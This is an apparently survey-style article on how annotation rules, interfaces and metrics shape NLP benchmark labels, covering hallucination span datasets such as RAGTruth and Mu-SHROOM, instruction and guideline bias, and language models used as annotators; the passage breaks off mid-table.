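The simplest option is to label whole sentences, as the annotators did for the benchmark in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026). This avoids disputes about where an error starts and ends, but a sentence with one wrong year then counts as entirely wrong. The problem gets worse when researchers convert such labels into finer ones. *CORTEX* (2026) derives word-level labels from a dataset in which GPT-4o labelled sentences, by treating every word of a bad sentence as hallucinated.

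Annotators also need something to judge the text against. RAGTruth covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents and a language model answers from them. Its annotators therefore compared each response only with the supplied documents. Even a true statement counts as a hallucination if the documents don't support it. When a recipe said to stir in onions and the model wrote "cooked onions", the annotators marked an error. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* is more lenient because its annotators could label a sentence "Supplementary", which counts as faithful to the source.

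Omissions are hard to mark because a span has to cover words in the text. If a summary of a drug leaflet leaves out the main warning, the annotator has nothing to highlight.

| | RAGTruth | Mu-SHROOM | WMT translation evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | answers, summaries and business descriptions | answers to factual questions in 14 languages | translations |
| How much to mark | the span with the hallucinated information | the fewest characters that need editing or deleting | the faulty stretch, rated minor or major |
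| Judged against | the supplied documents | Wikipedia | the text in the original language |
| Omissions | no span | no span | can lower an overall score |

### RAGTruth

Niu and colleagues gave six language models three tasks: answering everyday questions from web passages, summarising news, and describing a restaurant or bar from structured data and customer reviews. Annotators marked 14,289 spans of text as errors in the 17,790 responses. Two people labelled each response independently, agreeing 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% of the time on spans. If their labels differed considerably, the response went to a third review. Annotators classified each error as a conflict with the source or a baseless addition, and as evident or subtle. Baseless additions were much more common.

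The business descriptions are 35% of the responses but contain 65% of the spans. About 69% of them have at least one error, compared with about 30% of the answers and summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that features of the task may therefore correlate with the hallucination label. By the published counts, a program that flagged every business description and nothing else would get an F1 of 61% for telling faulty responses from clean ones on the whole corpus. GPT-4-turbo, prompted to look for hallucinations, got 63% on the test set.

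Two annotation rules account for up to a quarter of all the spans. The first counts unsupported statements as hallucinations even if they may be true, and it covers 13.5% of spans. The second counts it as a hallucination when a model treats an empty field in the business data as a "no". For example, models often wrote that a business had no outdoor seating when that field was empty, which meant the information was unknown. Such cases make up 11.5% of spans.

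The rule about empty fields can reverse a comparison. In the business descriptions, GPT-4 had 0.27 marked spans per hundred words and GPT-3.5 had 0.18. But 209 of GPT-4's 354 spans come from empty fields, compared with 69 of GPT-3.5's 384. Without those spans, GPT-4 would have the lower density, about 0.11 compared with 0.15. Niu and colleagues gave both groups of spans their own tags, so users who prefer other conventions can remove them.

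### Ten times as many errors

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two re-annotations of RAGTruth's test set. For the first, RAGTruth++, two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the answers and summaries, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. The original annotators had agreed closely with each other, but they evidently missed most of what a stricter reader would mark.

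Yu and colleagues made the second version, RAGTruth-Enhance, themselves. They had a language model check 2,675 responses, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 where its output differed from the original labels. The new version has 3.1 times as many spans as the original. The original annotators had marked nothing in 676 of the responses.

Some of the additions are plain errors that the original annotators overlooked. One source reports an illness among 95 passengers and 5 crew, which the model turned into "100 passengers and 5 crew". Numerical and logical errors like this make up 25% of the 3,540 added spans. Another 39% are generalisations that go beyond the source, such as calling a country "a common route" when the source calls it the easiest one, and 18% are inferences stated as fact. The number of generalisations and inferences marked depends on how strictly annotators read,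 so part of the increase reflects a stricter convention.

The review process may also have pushed the count up. Yu and colleagues give 1,546 as both the number of responses the model flagged and the number whose labels changed. If both figures are right, the reviewers never upheld the original labels on a flagged response. They also checked 70 responses the model had not flagged, and found over 98% of those labels correct.

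LettuceDetect is a detector trained on RAGTruth's original labels. Tested against the new labels in RAGTruth++, 91% of the characters it marked were in the gold spans, but it found only 13.5% of the gold characters. Yu and colleagues' own system found 34%, with a precision of 51%. They think its precision is low because it often marks a whole sentence where the gold span is shorter.

### Mu-SHROOM

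Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, describe Mu-SHROOM, a competition in which 43 teams tried to find hallucinated spans. The organisers wrote questions answerable from a Wikipedia page and had language models answer them without the page. They then chose answers that seemed to contain errors, so the share of faulty answers does not measure how often models hallucinate. Annotators marked the fewest characters that someone would have to edit or delete to correct the answer, and focused on content words.

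To measure agreement, the organisers took every character that at least one annotator had marked and averaged the share of annotators who marked it. The test sets scored 0.87 in Italian, 0.58 in Chinese, 0.51 in Spanish and 0.49 in English, with the other ten languages between 0.71 and 0.81. The three lowest-scoring languages had the most annotators, up to twelve in English. Having more annotators lowers the score, because a character marked by only one person scores lower in a larger group. This effect doesn't explain the whole gap. The English and Chinese annotators also had no briefing session, unlike the others.

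Mu-SHROOM's labels don't distinguish types of error. In samples of 100 outputs per language, the organisers counted 97 factual and 7 fluency mistakes in Arabic, but 46 factual and 68 fluency mistakes in Basque. Garbled text is hard to mark under a rule about facts. In one Chinese answer about a film director, annotators marked only some of the characters in a nonsensical phrase that translates as "18% White".

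That example comes from *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which re-annotated the 150 Chinese test items with a different method. Forty people corrected the answers, with four working on each, and whatever they deleted counted as hallucinated. The table gives the average number of hallucinated tokens per answer, depending on how many annotators have to agree.

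| Annotators who must agree | Marking spans (Mu-SHROOM) | Rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting finds more hallucinations and produces more agreement. The difference is large, but more deleted words don't necessarily mean more errors. One answer gave *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added a sentence about the prize it won at Cannes. The rewriter replaced the title and deleted the second sentence. The film did win that prize, but the sentence no longer belonged in the answer. A single mistake thus led to the deletion of more than twenty words in the English translation.

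The agreement figures, 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for marking spans, are also hard to compare. With six annotators, the formula can't give a value below 0.4, so 0.462 would mean that they split almost evenly on the average token, even counting tokens with nothing wrong. The calculation for Mu-SHROOM may have left out the tokens that nobody marked, which could explain the low figure.

### Translation errors

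The WMT evaluations are yearly comparisons of translation systems. According to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), professional translators marked spans of characters in the 2024 outputs as minor or major errors. The spans could start or end inside a word, but they could not overlap.

*Error Span Annotation* (2024) sets out this method (ESA). An older method, MQM, requires trained experts who also give each error a type, such as a mistranslation. ESA drops the types and has annotators give an overall score from 0 to 100. Annotators were 32% faster with ESA and agreed more, both with each other and with their own earlier work. However, ESA labels can't be used to compute the shares of error types. The ESA data that *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) uses for comparison averages 0.45 error spans per translation, with 63% of errors minor and 37% major.

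Scores computed from the spans alone did worse than the full method, which includes an overall score. An omission can lower the overall score even though it has no words to mark. A newer version, *Contrastive ESA* (2026), shows annotators several translations at once and describes what each score range means. For example, a translation with "noticeable inaccuracies or omissions" belongs between 45 and 60.

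### Long errors outweigh short ones

RAGTruth's official metric compares the characters a system marked with those in the gold spans, and recent work such as *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) still uses it. Scoring by character or word is more lenient than exact match, but it gives longer errors more weight.

Suppose an answer has three one-word errors, each in its own 12-word sentence, and one unsupported clause of 15 words. The gold labels cover 18 words.

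| Detector | Word precision | Word recall | Word F1 | Errors found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A marks only the clause | 1.00 | 15/18 = 0.83 | 0.91 | 1 of 4 |
| B marks only the three wrong words | 1.00 | 3/18 = 0.17 | 0.29 | 3 of 4 |
| C marks the clause and the three whole sentences | 18/51 = 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 4 of 4 |

Detector A gets by far the best F1 but misses three of the four errors. If those three are a wrong dose, a wrong date and a wrong name, a user would probably prefer B or C. The marking rule matters just as much. If the annotators had marked whole sentences, the gold labels would cover 51 words, A's recall would fall to 29% and C would get a perfect score.

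Counting errors instead of words gives each error equal weight, but it requires a rule for how much overlap counts as finding one. A common threshold is that the words shared by the two spans must make up at least half of all the words they cover together. Under that rule, C finds only the clause, because each 12-word sentence contains just one gold word.

The same shift appears in real data. In *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), annotators marked passages in 50 news articles that could trigger a cognitive bias in a reader, such as a claim that gains credibility by repetition. The articles are human-written and the passages are not errors, but the boundary problem is the same. Passages that stress the negative make up 14.5% of the spans but only about 9% of the marked words, because they are short. Passages that suggest a false link between events make up 7% of the spans and about 13% of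 the words. Scoring by word instead of by span therefore gives less weight to the negative passages and more to the false links.

### The same fault at different lengths

Al Sikaiti and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing*, built a benchmark of writing problems in the introductions and related-work sections of scientific papers. Under their guidelines, annotators marked just the citation for a formatting error, a phrase or sentence for a claim without a citation, and several sentences or a paragraph for a passage that lists earlier work without connecting it.

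Four annotators still marked different lengths of text for the same error. One sentence in the data begins "In contrast to most prior work" but cites no prior work. Two annotators marked those six words, and the other two marked the whole 21-word sentence. The two spans share only 6 of 21 words (29%), so they wouldn't match under the half-overlap rule that Al Sikaiti and Kochmar use to score systems. Under the guidelines, annotators should mark a phrase if it is self-contained and otherwise the full sentence, which allows either choice.

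The choice of agreement measure also affects which error categories look reliable. On ten documents that all four annotators marked, missing connections between cited works had the lowest word-level κ (0.33) but the highest span F1 (0.69). Formatting errors had the highest κ (0.83) but an F1 of 0.49.

On passages that fail to relate earlier work to the authors' own argument, one model got a span F1 of 0.99 but a κ of 0. Al Sikaiti and Kochmar attribute this to models finding the right region but not its exact boundaries. But a κ of 0 is chance level, and it can occur with a near-perfect F1 only if the gold spans cover at least half of the scored text. A system could then do well by marking nearly everything.

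Fettach and De Bie tried to settle how long a span should be by defining it as the shortest continuous fragment whose removal would eliminate the trigger. The two annotators' marked words still overlapped with an average F1 of only 0.50 across the nine categories, and the average span was 17 words long. Asking for the shortest fragment doesn't help much when annotators disagree about what produces the effect.

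The rule for admitting items also affects the makeup of the gold labels. Annotators rated their confidence in each trigger from 1 to 3. High-confidence triggers went into the gold labels, less certain ones went in if both annotators had marked them, and a third person decided the rest. A confident annotator can therefore add items that the other didn't mark. Repetition accounts for 57% of the spans, partly because each restatement of a claim can add another span.

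### Language models as annotators

Language models often detect that a text has a problem but mark the wrong words. On RAGTruth, GPT-4-turbo flagged 98% of the faulty responses, although it also flagged many clean ones. Only 18% of the characters it marked were in the gold spans. Its prompt explained how to treat empty fields but not how far a span should extend. Niu and colleagues trained a weaker model, Llama-2-13B, on the labels, and it reached a character-level F1 of 53%, compared with 28% for GPT-4-turbo. As with names, the labelled examples probably taught it the annotators' habits as well as how to spot errors.

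Yu and colleagues found a wider gap with GPT-4o mini. When they asked it directly for the faulty spans in RAGTruth++, it got an F1 of 0.73 for deciding which answers were faulty and 0.08 for locating the spans.

These models are old, but the gap persists in newer work. Fettach and De Bie tested six leading models of 2026 on the news articles. The models came close to the annotators at deciding which triggers an article contained. At locating the passages, the best model reached an F1 of 0.22, which Fettach and De Bie compare with 0.50 between the annotators. The models seemed to react to surface cues. On average they found a negative slant in 39 articles, but only 23 have that gold label. Most of the passages they marked for that trigger were not triggers at all, so the disagreement is not only about boundaries.

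Models also increasingly supply the gold labels. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth to three more language models by having Qwen2.5-32B mark the hallucinated spans, and concludes that the labels are accurate enough to train on. A more cautious approach is to have people correct a model's suggestions. In *Responsible AI in NLP* (Powers, Raza and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o proposed spans of socially biased language and five reviewers corrected them. Agreement between reviewers was a span F1 of 0.82, which is high for a subjective category. Starting from a model's suggestions may have raised it, as it raised one model's scores on PreCo.

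When translators corrected suggested error spans in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, 78.5% of their changes to a span's size shortened it. They also gave lower overall scores than translators who worked without suggestions.

### Keeping the disagreement

Most of these benchmarks reduce several annotators' marks to one gold span. Soft labels instead record the share of annotators who marked each word. In the sentence about prior work, the first six words would get 1.0 and the other fifteen 0.5. A majority vote would keep only the first six words, but a fifth annotator who marked the whole sentence would extend the gold span to all 21. With soft labels, the fifth annotator would only raise the value for the other fifteen words from 0.5 to 0.6.

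Mu-SHROOM publishes soft labels, which give the share of annotators who marked each character as hallucinated. A system predicts the probability that each character is hallucinated, and its score is the rank correlation (ρ) between those probabilities and the annotators' shares. This rewards intermediate probabilities where annotators disagree. Mu-SHROOM also scores how much a system's spans overlap with those marked by a majority of annotators, using Jaccard similarity over characters.

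The main drawback is the need for extra annotators, each of whom has to spend time reading the answer and checking it against Wikipedia. If half of all annotators would mark a word, three of them will be unanimous a quarter of the time, making the label look certain when it isn't. With six annotators, this happens 3% of the time. Most Mu-SHROOM languages had three annotators.

Soft labels also mix disagreement with carelessness. If one of three annotators overlooks a wrong date, the date gets the same 0.67 as a phrase that one annotator considered harmless. Soft labels don't change the weight of long errors either, since every character in a clause still counts separately.

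Systems that only output spans are also at a disadvantage. Submissions that relied on prompting a language model did about as well as the others on overlap but slightly worse on ρ. The organisers ranked teams by overlap to make the competition easier to enter and used ρ only to break ties. The winner in Spanish had an overlap of 0.53 and a ρ of 0.01.

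## How instructions to annotators change the data

Two projects that define a name or an argument the same way can still collect different data if they differ in the wording of their instructions, the examples they show, the order of their questions or the layout of the screen. The effects depend on whether annotators write a benchmark's items or only label existing text.

### Annotators who write the questions

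Crowd workers wrote the questions for many question-answering benchmarks after reading a short task description and a few sample questions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) suspected that workers copy the samples, an effect they call instruction bias. They took the instructions of 14 benchmarks, most of them for question answering, and searched the samples by hand for recurring sequences of at least two words. They merged sequences that had similar meanings or shared many words, and kept the most frequent pattern for each benchmark. On average, this pattern appears in 72.7% of the samples and 60.5% of the collected items.

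| Benchmark | Subject | Most frequent pattern | Samples with it | Test questions with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MC-TACO, part on durations | common sense about time | "How long did" | 3 of 3 | 88% |
| SciQA | science | "What is" | 6 of 6 | 85% |
| DROP | reasoning with numbers | "How many yards" (or points, years) | 7 of 10 | 63% |
| QUOREF | coreference | "What is the name" | 4 of 11 | 60% |
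| MultiRC | complex questions about a passage | "What is" | 1 of 7 | 42% |

The evidence is better for some rows than for others. Two fifths of the MultiRC questions start with "What is", but people write such questions without seeing a sample, and one sample in seven can hardly explain so large a share. Parmar and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no naturally occurring questions to compare with. For MC-TACO and QUOREF, however, they ran a control in which workers got the instructions without any samples. The pattern was much rarer, so the samples must have caused part of it. QUOREF is supposed to cover coreference in general, but three in five of its test questions ask for a name.

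To see how this affects scores, Parmar and colleagues trained T5, a 2020 language model, on several of the benchmarks and scored it separately on questions with and without the pattern. These are average F1 scores on the six benchmarks where they tested both sizes of T5.

| Model and training data | Questions with the pattern | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5-base, trained only on questions with the pattern | 52.6 | 44.0 |
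| T5-base, trained on all questions | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| T5-large, trained only on questions with the pattern | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| T5-large, trained on all questions | 54.8 | 53.4 |

(The paper's own averages show a bigger difference between the two sizes, but they include DROP for the smaller size only, and there the system was a different model.)

The effect was largest in DROP. A model trained only on questions like "How many yards" scored 75.7 on such questions and 31.8 on the rest. A model trained on all of DROP scored 76.0 and 78.9 on the same two groups, so the pattern did no visible harm when the training data included other questions.

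Parmar and colleagues conclude that instruction bias inflates scores. That is likely for the smaller model, though the questions without the pattern may simply be harder. The larger model, trained on all the data, scored higher on those questions than on the ones with the pattern in three of the six benchmarks. When a model scores differently on the two kinds of question, its overall score depends on how many of each the benchmark contains. On QUOREF, T5-base scored 86.7 on questions that ask for a name and 73.1 on the others, which gives about 81 overall. If only a fifth of the questions asked for a name, the same model would score about 76.

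Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random selection from a growing pool of varied questions, and checking for recurring patterns during collection.

### A word that spread from the guidelines

A single word can spread from the instructions to the data in the same way. Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, studied CCPE-M, a set of conversations in which trained people played a digital assistant and asked others about their taste in films. The assistants' guidelines are 324 words long, and 20 of those words are forms of "like". The assistants used the word in their first turn in 72% of the conversations, and when they did, 58% of the people they were questioning used it in their first reply.

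Hansen and Søgaard trained BERT to detect whether a sentence expresses a preference, and whether that preference is for a film, a genre or a person. They tested it on a version of the test set in which they had replaced the verb "like" 219 times, and on 211 sentences from Reddit discussions of films. For the last column of the table, they trained the model after replacing some uses of "like" in the training data with other phrases, such as "appreciate" and "get a kick out of".

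| Test sentences | F1, original training data | F1, varied training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, with "like" | 79.1 | 78.7 |
| "love" | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| "was incredibly affected by" | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| "have as my all time favorite movie" | 74.4 | 76.9 |
| "am out of this world passionate about" | 73.8 | 78.2 |
| Reddit | 65.9 | 67.5 |

Hansen and Søgaard report drops of 5.3% and 13.2%, meaning percentage points. The 5.3-point drop was the largest from four replacements. Swapping in "love", the most natural synonym, caused a drop of only 0.3 points. Few people would use the longer phrases about a film, so some of the 5.3-point drop may come from odd English. Varying the training data recovered 4.5 of the 5.3 points but only 1.6 of the 13.2 points on Reddit. Most of the Reddit gap must therefore have other causes, such as the difference between transcribed speech and written comments.

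In a small experiment, Hansen and Søgaard tested whether people repeat a question's wording in their answers. Crowd workers imagined being asked which films they "like", "love" or "prefer" and wrote an answer, giving 40 answers for each verb. They were much more likely to use a verb if it had been in the question.

The order of instructions can matter too. The theatre and cinema bookings in Taskmaster-1, another set of conversations, come from two versions of the guidelines. The film title came before the city in 75% of the conversations when the guidelines listed it first, and in 57% when they listed the city first. Hansen and Søgaard call this a clear influence, but the name of the theatre came after the city in about nine conversations out of ten under both versions. The guidelines seem to have changed the order only where people's own preference was weak.

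### Four definitions of an argument

If annotators only label existing text, researchers can give the same text to several groups with different instructions and compare the labels. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, did this with 600 sentences from the web, half about cloning and half about the minimum wage. They took guidelines for finding arguments from four earlier studies and adapted them to fit the same sentences. One set of guidelines was not public, so they rebuilt it from the description in the study's paper, and that study's authors confirmed that the result was similar. They recruited 1,013 American annotators, in equal numbers by gender and by politics (liberal or conservative), and each person labelled about ten sentences under one set of guidelines.

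The last column of the table shows how well BERT reproduced each group's labels after training on about 17,000 other sentences from the same collection. The original labels in that collection follow guideline 3.

| Guideline | What to mark | Share marked differs by | BERT's F1, lowest to highest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | opinionated claims, whatever the topic | none of the three | 0.59 to 0.63 |
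| 2 | claims for or against the topic | politics, gender | 0.65 to 0.67 |
| 3 | claims for or against the topic, with evidence or reasoning | politics, gender, age | 0.69 to 0.72 |
| 4 | evidence for or against the topic | politics, gender, age | 0.58 to 0.60 |

Changing the guideline moved BERT's score by up to 13 points, while changing the group of annotators moved it by at most 4. At least for a benchmark's overall score, this is a reason to worry about the definition before the annotators. The groups still differed systematically. Under guidelines 2 to 4, men and conservatives marked more sentences as arguments than women and liberals did, and conservative men marked the most.

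Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues find that the complexity of the guidelines doesn't explain why only some of them divide the groups. One possible explanation is that annotators' views of the minimum wage affect their labels less under guideline 1, the only one that doesn't ask whether a sentence supports or opposes something. This is a guess, because the study includes only one such guideline.

They also report low agreement between the groups. That figure is harder to interpret because only one person from each group labelled each sentence under each guideline. Two people from the same group, such as two liberal women, might have disagreed just as often.

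### Five versions of one screen

It is no surprise that guidelines with different definitions of an argument lead to different labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) kept the definitions fixed and changed only how the task appeared on screen. They randomly assigned 917 American crowd workers to five versions of a task on 3,000 tweets. Everyone read the same tutorial, which defined hate speech and offensive language and gave examples, and three people labelled each tweet in each version.

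| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

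The fourth version produced a quarter more hate speech labels than the first, from the same tweets and definitions. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators who went through all the tweets twice, once for each question, used each label less often when its question came second. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as the reason. They also cite an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) with a larger order effect, in which 46.6% of tweets were labeled hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

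Kern and colleagues then trained a BERT model on the labels from each version and tested each model on the labels from all five. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. For offensive language, it ranged from 0.772 for the model trained on single-screen labels to 0.802, and for hate speech, from 0.681 to 0.704. The models' predictions also differed, most of all for offensive language, where the single-screen model was the outlier.

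These effects on models are small. A model also did no better on labels from the version it was trained on than on labels from the others. The screen therefore seems to change how many tweets people label without creating a convention that a model can learn, such as leaving "the" out of a name.

### Inserting a connective or writing a question

Some tasks are too technical for crowd workers, so researchers turn them into easier ones. One such task is to label the relation between two neighbouring sentences when no word like "because" connects them. The second sentence may give a result of the first, add detail, contrast with it or simply add another fact (a "conjunction").

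In *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of asking crowdworkers how two sentences are related. They used about 1,200 sentence pairs from novels, Wikipedia, the European Parliament and the *Wall Street Journal*. In the first method, workers type a connecting word that fits between the sentences, such as "consequently", and then pick a less ambiguous one from a list. In the second, they turn one sentence into a question that the other answers, such as "What is the result of Caesar being assassinated?" Answers from both methods are converted into the same set of labels. Ten workers annotated each pair with each method.

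The two methods shared at least one label on 88% of the pairs, counting only labels with two or more votes, but the full sets of labels matched on only 6%. Each method pushed workers towards particular labels:

- Workers who inserted connectives chose "result" too often, judging by experts' labels. In a passage on semiconductors, many inserted "as a result", which fits inside the first sentence ("as a result, a junction is created") but doesn't connect it to the second.
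- "Despite this" fits almost anywhere, so relations that were really contrasts often got the label for a denied expectation.
- Some rare relations have no natural connective. Workers could express them only as a question.
- Workers who wrote questions overused "detail", partly because the instructions let them ask about a single phrase in a sentence.
- The prompt "After what" confused workers, and some of them reversed the order of events.

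Pyatkin and colleagues also trained a model on labels from connectives and measured how often it predicted the workers' most common label.

| Test sentences | Connective labels, genre in the training data | Connective labels, genre left out | Question labels, genre in the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| European Parliament | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Novels | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

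The model's score fell 10 to 18 points when the way of asking workers changed, and 2 to 6 points when the genre was unfamiliar. Part of the larger drop may be due to noisier test labels, which are harder for any model to predict, since workers who wrote questions agreed with each other slightly less.

Different people had worked on each version, 199 on connectives and 43 on questions, so some of the difference could also come from the workers. Yung and Demberg (2024) partly avoided this problem in *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation*. They had workers relabel DiscoGeM, a collection of about 6,500 sentence pairs, by choosing from 28 given connectives instead of typing them freely as in the original task, and 91 of the original workers came back.

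| | Typed freely | Chosen from a list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of votes for the top label | 51% | 40% |
| Different labels per pair, out of ten votes | 4.3 | 6.3 |

When each method assigns one label per pair, the two methods agree on only 42.5% of the pairs. Workers who typed freely chose "result" and "conjunction" about twice as often as workers using the other method, and half of the relation types were never the final label for any pair. Workers who did both versions showed the same shift on the same pairs, so the task caused it, not the choice of workers.

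Free typing does better than choosing from a list on agreement, the usual standard, but using it would leave half of the relation types out of the gold labels. Yung and Demberg defend the list by pointing to sentence pairs where its labels match those for the German, French and Czech versions of the text. This is weak support, because workers also chose the labels for those versions from a list.

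### One intended reading or many

Some of these disagreements look like failures only if everyone should have given the same answer. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that dataset makers should decide in advance whether they want annotators to agree. They can write prescriptive guidelines, which set out one view for annotators to apply, or descriptive guidelines, which let annotators give their own views.

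| | Prescriptive | Descriptive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suits | a company that wants a system to enforce its content rules | a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful |
| Disagreement means | a mistake by an annotator or a gap in the guidelines | a difference of opinion, or a mistake |
| Main difficulty | writing rules that cover nearly every case, and choosing whose view they encode | recruiting enough people from the right population |
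| One gold label per item | fits | discards the opinions the project set out to collect |

Röttger and colleagues gave 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators and measured agreement within each group using κ. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and reached a κ of 0.20. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and reached 0.78. The third answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and reached 0.15.

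The third group is the most useful example for readers of benchmark documentation. Its question about "criteria" sounded prescriptive, but without detailed rules its annotators agreed no more than those who gave their own opinions. A dataset made this way doesn't apply one view consistently or sample opinions properly. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets in the field have this problem because their makers never chose between those two aims.

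High agreement under prescriptive guidelines still doesn't show which rule produced a label. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) propose that annotators record the rule itself. Annotators see a list of written definitions but not the final categories. For each text *x* they select the set of definitions that apply, $\mathcal{G}_x$, and a table fixed beforehand then converts each definition into a category:

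$$x \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{annotator}\ }\; \mathcal{G}_x \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{fixed table}\ }\; \mathcal{C}_x .$$

For a tweet that calls women pigs, an annotator would select the definition that covers such insults, and the table would convert that definition to the label "sexist". Researchers who only want to separate hateful from harmless posts could apply another table to the same annotations, without paying anyone to read the tweets again. They could also see when two annotators reached the same category for different reasons.

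Several of the benchmarks discussed above would have been more useful if they had recorded which rule annotators applied in each case. Users of OntoNotes, for example, can't tell whether annotators left a phrase unlinked because of the rule on generic nouns or by oversight. RAGTruth records a little of this information, with a separate tag for hallucinations that come from empty data fields.

Ruggeri and colleagues make a proposal but do not test it. Hiding the categories from annotators may not achieve much, since a definition of a sexist insult makes the category obvious. Ruggeri and colleagues also expect that a model trained to predict the rules would no longer learn misleading shortcuts, but it could learn shortcuts to the rules too. The nearest precedent is a corpus of antisemitic tweets compiled by Jikeli and colleagues (2023), whose annotators gave both a label and the part of the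 definition that applied. Ruggeri and colleagues object that annotators could choose the label first and then look for a reason.

### Bias or a different question

Kern and colleagues describe two interpretations of their results. If each tweet has one true label, the effect of the screen is noise. If the labels from all five versions are equally valid, the researchers' choice of screen has changed the concept, which Kern and colleagues call "researcher-induced concept drift".

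One way to decide whether a difference in labels is a bias is to ask whether anybody would write its cause into a definition. Someone could reasonably require arguments to include evidence, or want to know what people personally find hateful. Labels collected under guidelines that differ on such points measure different things, and neither set is biased. But nobody would define hate speech so that it depends on whether the question about offensive language came first, so that effect is a bias, even though the experiment can't show which of the five versions is closest to the truth.

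Most of the other cases are mixed. The sample questions in QUOREF's instructions bias it as a test of coreference, though the same questions would be a fair test of finding names in a passage. Inserting "as a result" inside a single sentence is a mistake under any definition of the task. When annotators who type a connective freely and annotators who choose one from a list give different answers, both are often defensible because both relations hold. The first format is close to a test of which connective comes to mind first, and the second is close to a test of which one fits best.

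The gap between liberal and conservative annotators is a finding in a descriptive project, but in a prescriptive one it shows that the guidelines let annotators' politics affect their labels. The remedy is then a clearer rule or, as Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues recommend, a more balanced group of annotators.

The remedy depends on why the labels differ. Researchers can reduce an order effect by randomising the order, and they can offset the quirks of two methods by combining them. Pyatkin and colleagues simulated a second round in which workers checked every "result" label by writing questions. On the Wikipedia sentences, the share of pairs with at least one label in common with the experts rose from 85% to 91%. But if people answered different questions, averaging their labels doesn't give a valid answer to either question.

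### Instructions for language models that annotate

Language models now do much of this labelling. A model has only the written guidelines, while human annotators usually also get training and can discuss difficult cases. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, give an example of how much written guidelines can leave out. The team that built a scheme for classifying politicians' statements about EU summits reached an agreement score (α) of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Independent coders working from the published codebook (the usual name for annotation guidelines in the social sciences) reached about 0.43.

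Tai and Li use a model's mistakes to find gaps in annotation rules. They run the model on labelled documents, look for the categories it handles worst, and read five to ten documents for each common error. They then assign each error to one of four causes: the model broke a clear rule, the gold label is wrong or inconsistent, the rule is unclear, or no rule covers the case yet. They rewrite only the unclear rules and test the new version on other documents.

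One of Tai and Li's two codebooks sorts news reports on political violence in Pakistan into twelve types. It originally described "Other" only as whatever was hard to categorise, and it counted any body found with bullet wounds as an assassination. Tai and Li revised it to state when "Other" applies and to require signs that the killer had singled out the victim before a death counts as an assassination. With the revised codebook, the F1 of Llama 3.3 70B on "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535 on new documents, while its average F1 over all twelve types barely changed.

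The same wording can help one model and hurt another. On the EU statements, Tai and Li added a clause to fix an error by Google's Gemma 4 31B. The clause raised Gemma's F1 on the category concerned by 4.4 points and lowered Llama's by 2.9. Guidelines tuned to one model may therefore partly reflect that model's quirks. Tai and Li also warn that a higher F1 shows only that the new wording reproduces the gold labels better, not that it defines the concept better.

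*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested whether clearer rules help both people and models. For the task of deciding whether a text concerns an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers added clearer definitions, rules for what to include and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among three human coders rose from an α of about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed better with the humans, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions.

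The human gain is probably inflated, because the three coders, Nakamura, Tan and Yean, had written the new rules and were labelling the same 100 texts for a second time. This doesn't explain the models' gains, since the models had only the text of the rules.

A model can score better without applying the written definitions, since it may already associate a label such as "march" with the right texts. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by swapping the definitions, so that "march" might be paired with the definition of another type of protest. A model that follows the codebook should change its answers to match.

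| Texts | Answers that follow the swapped definitions | Answers that keep the original meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% |
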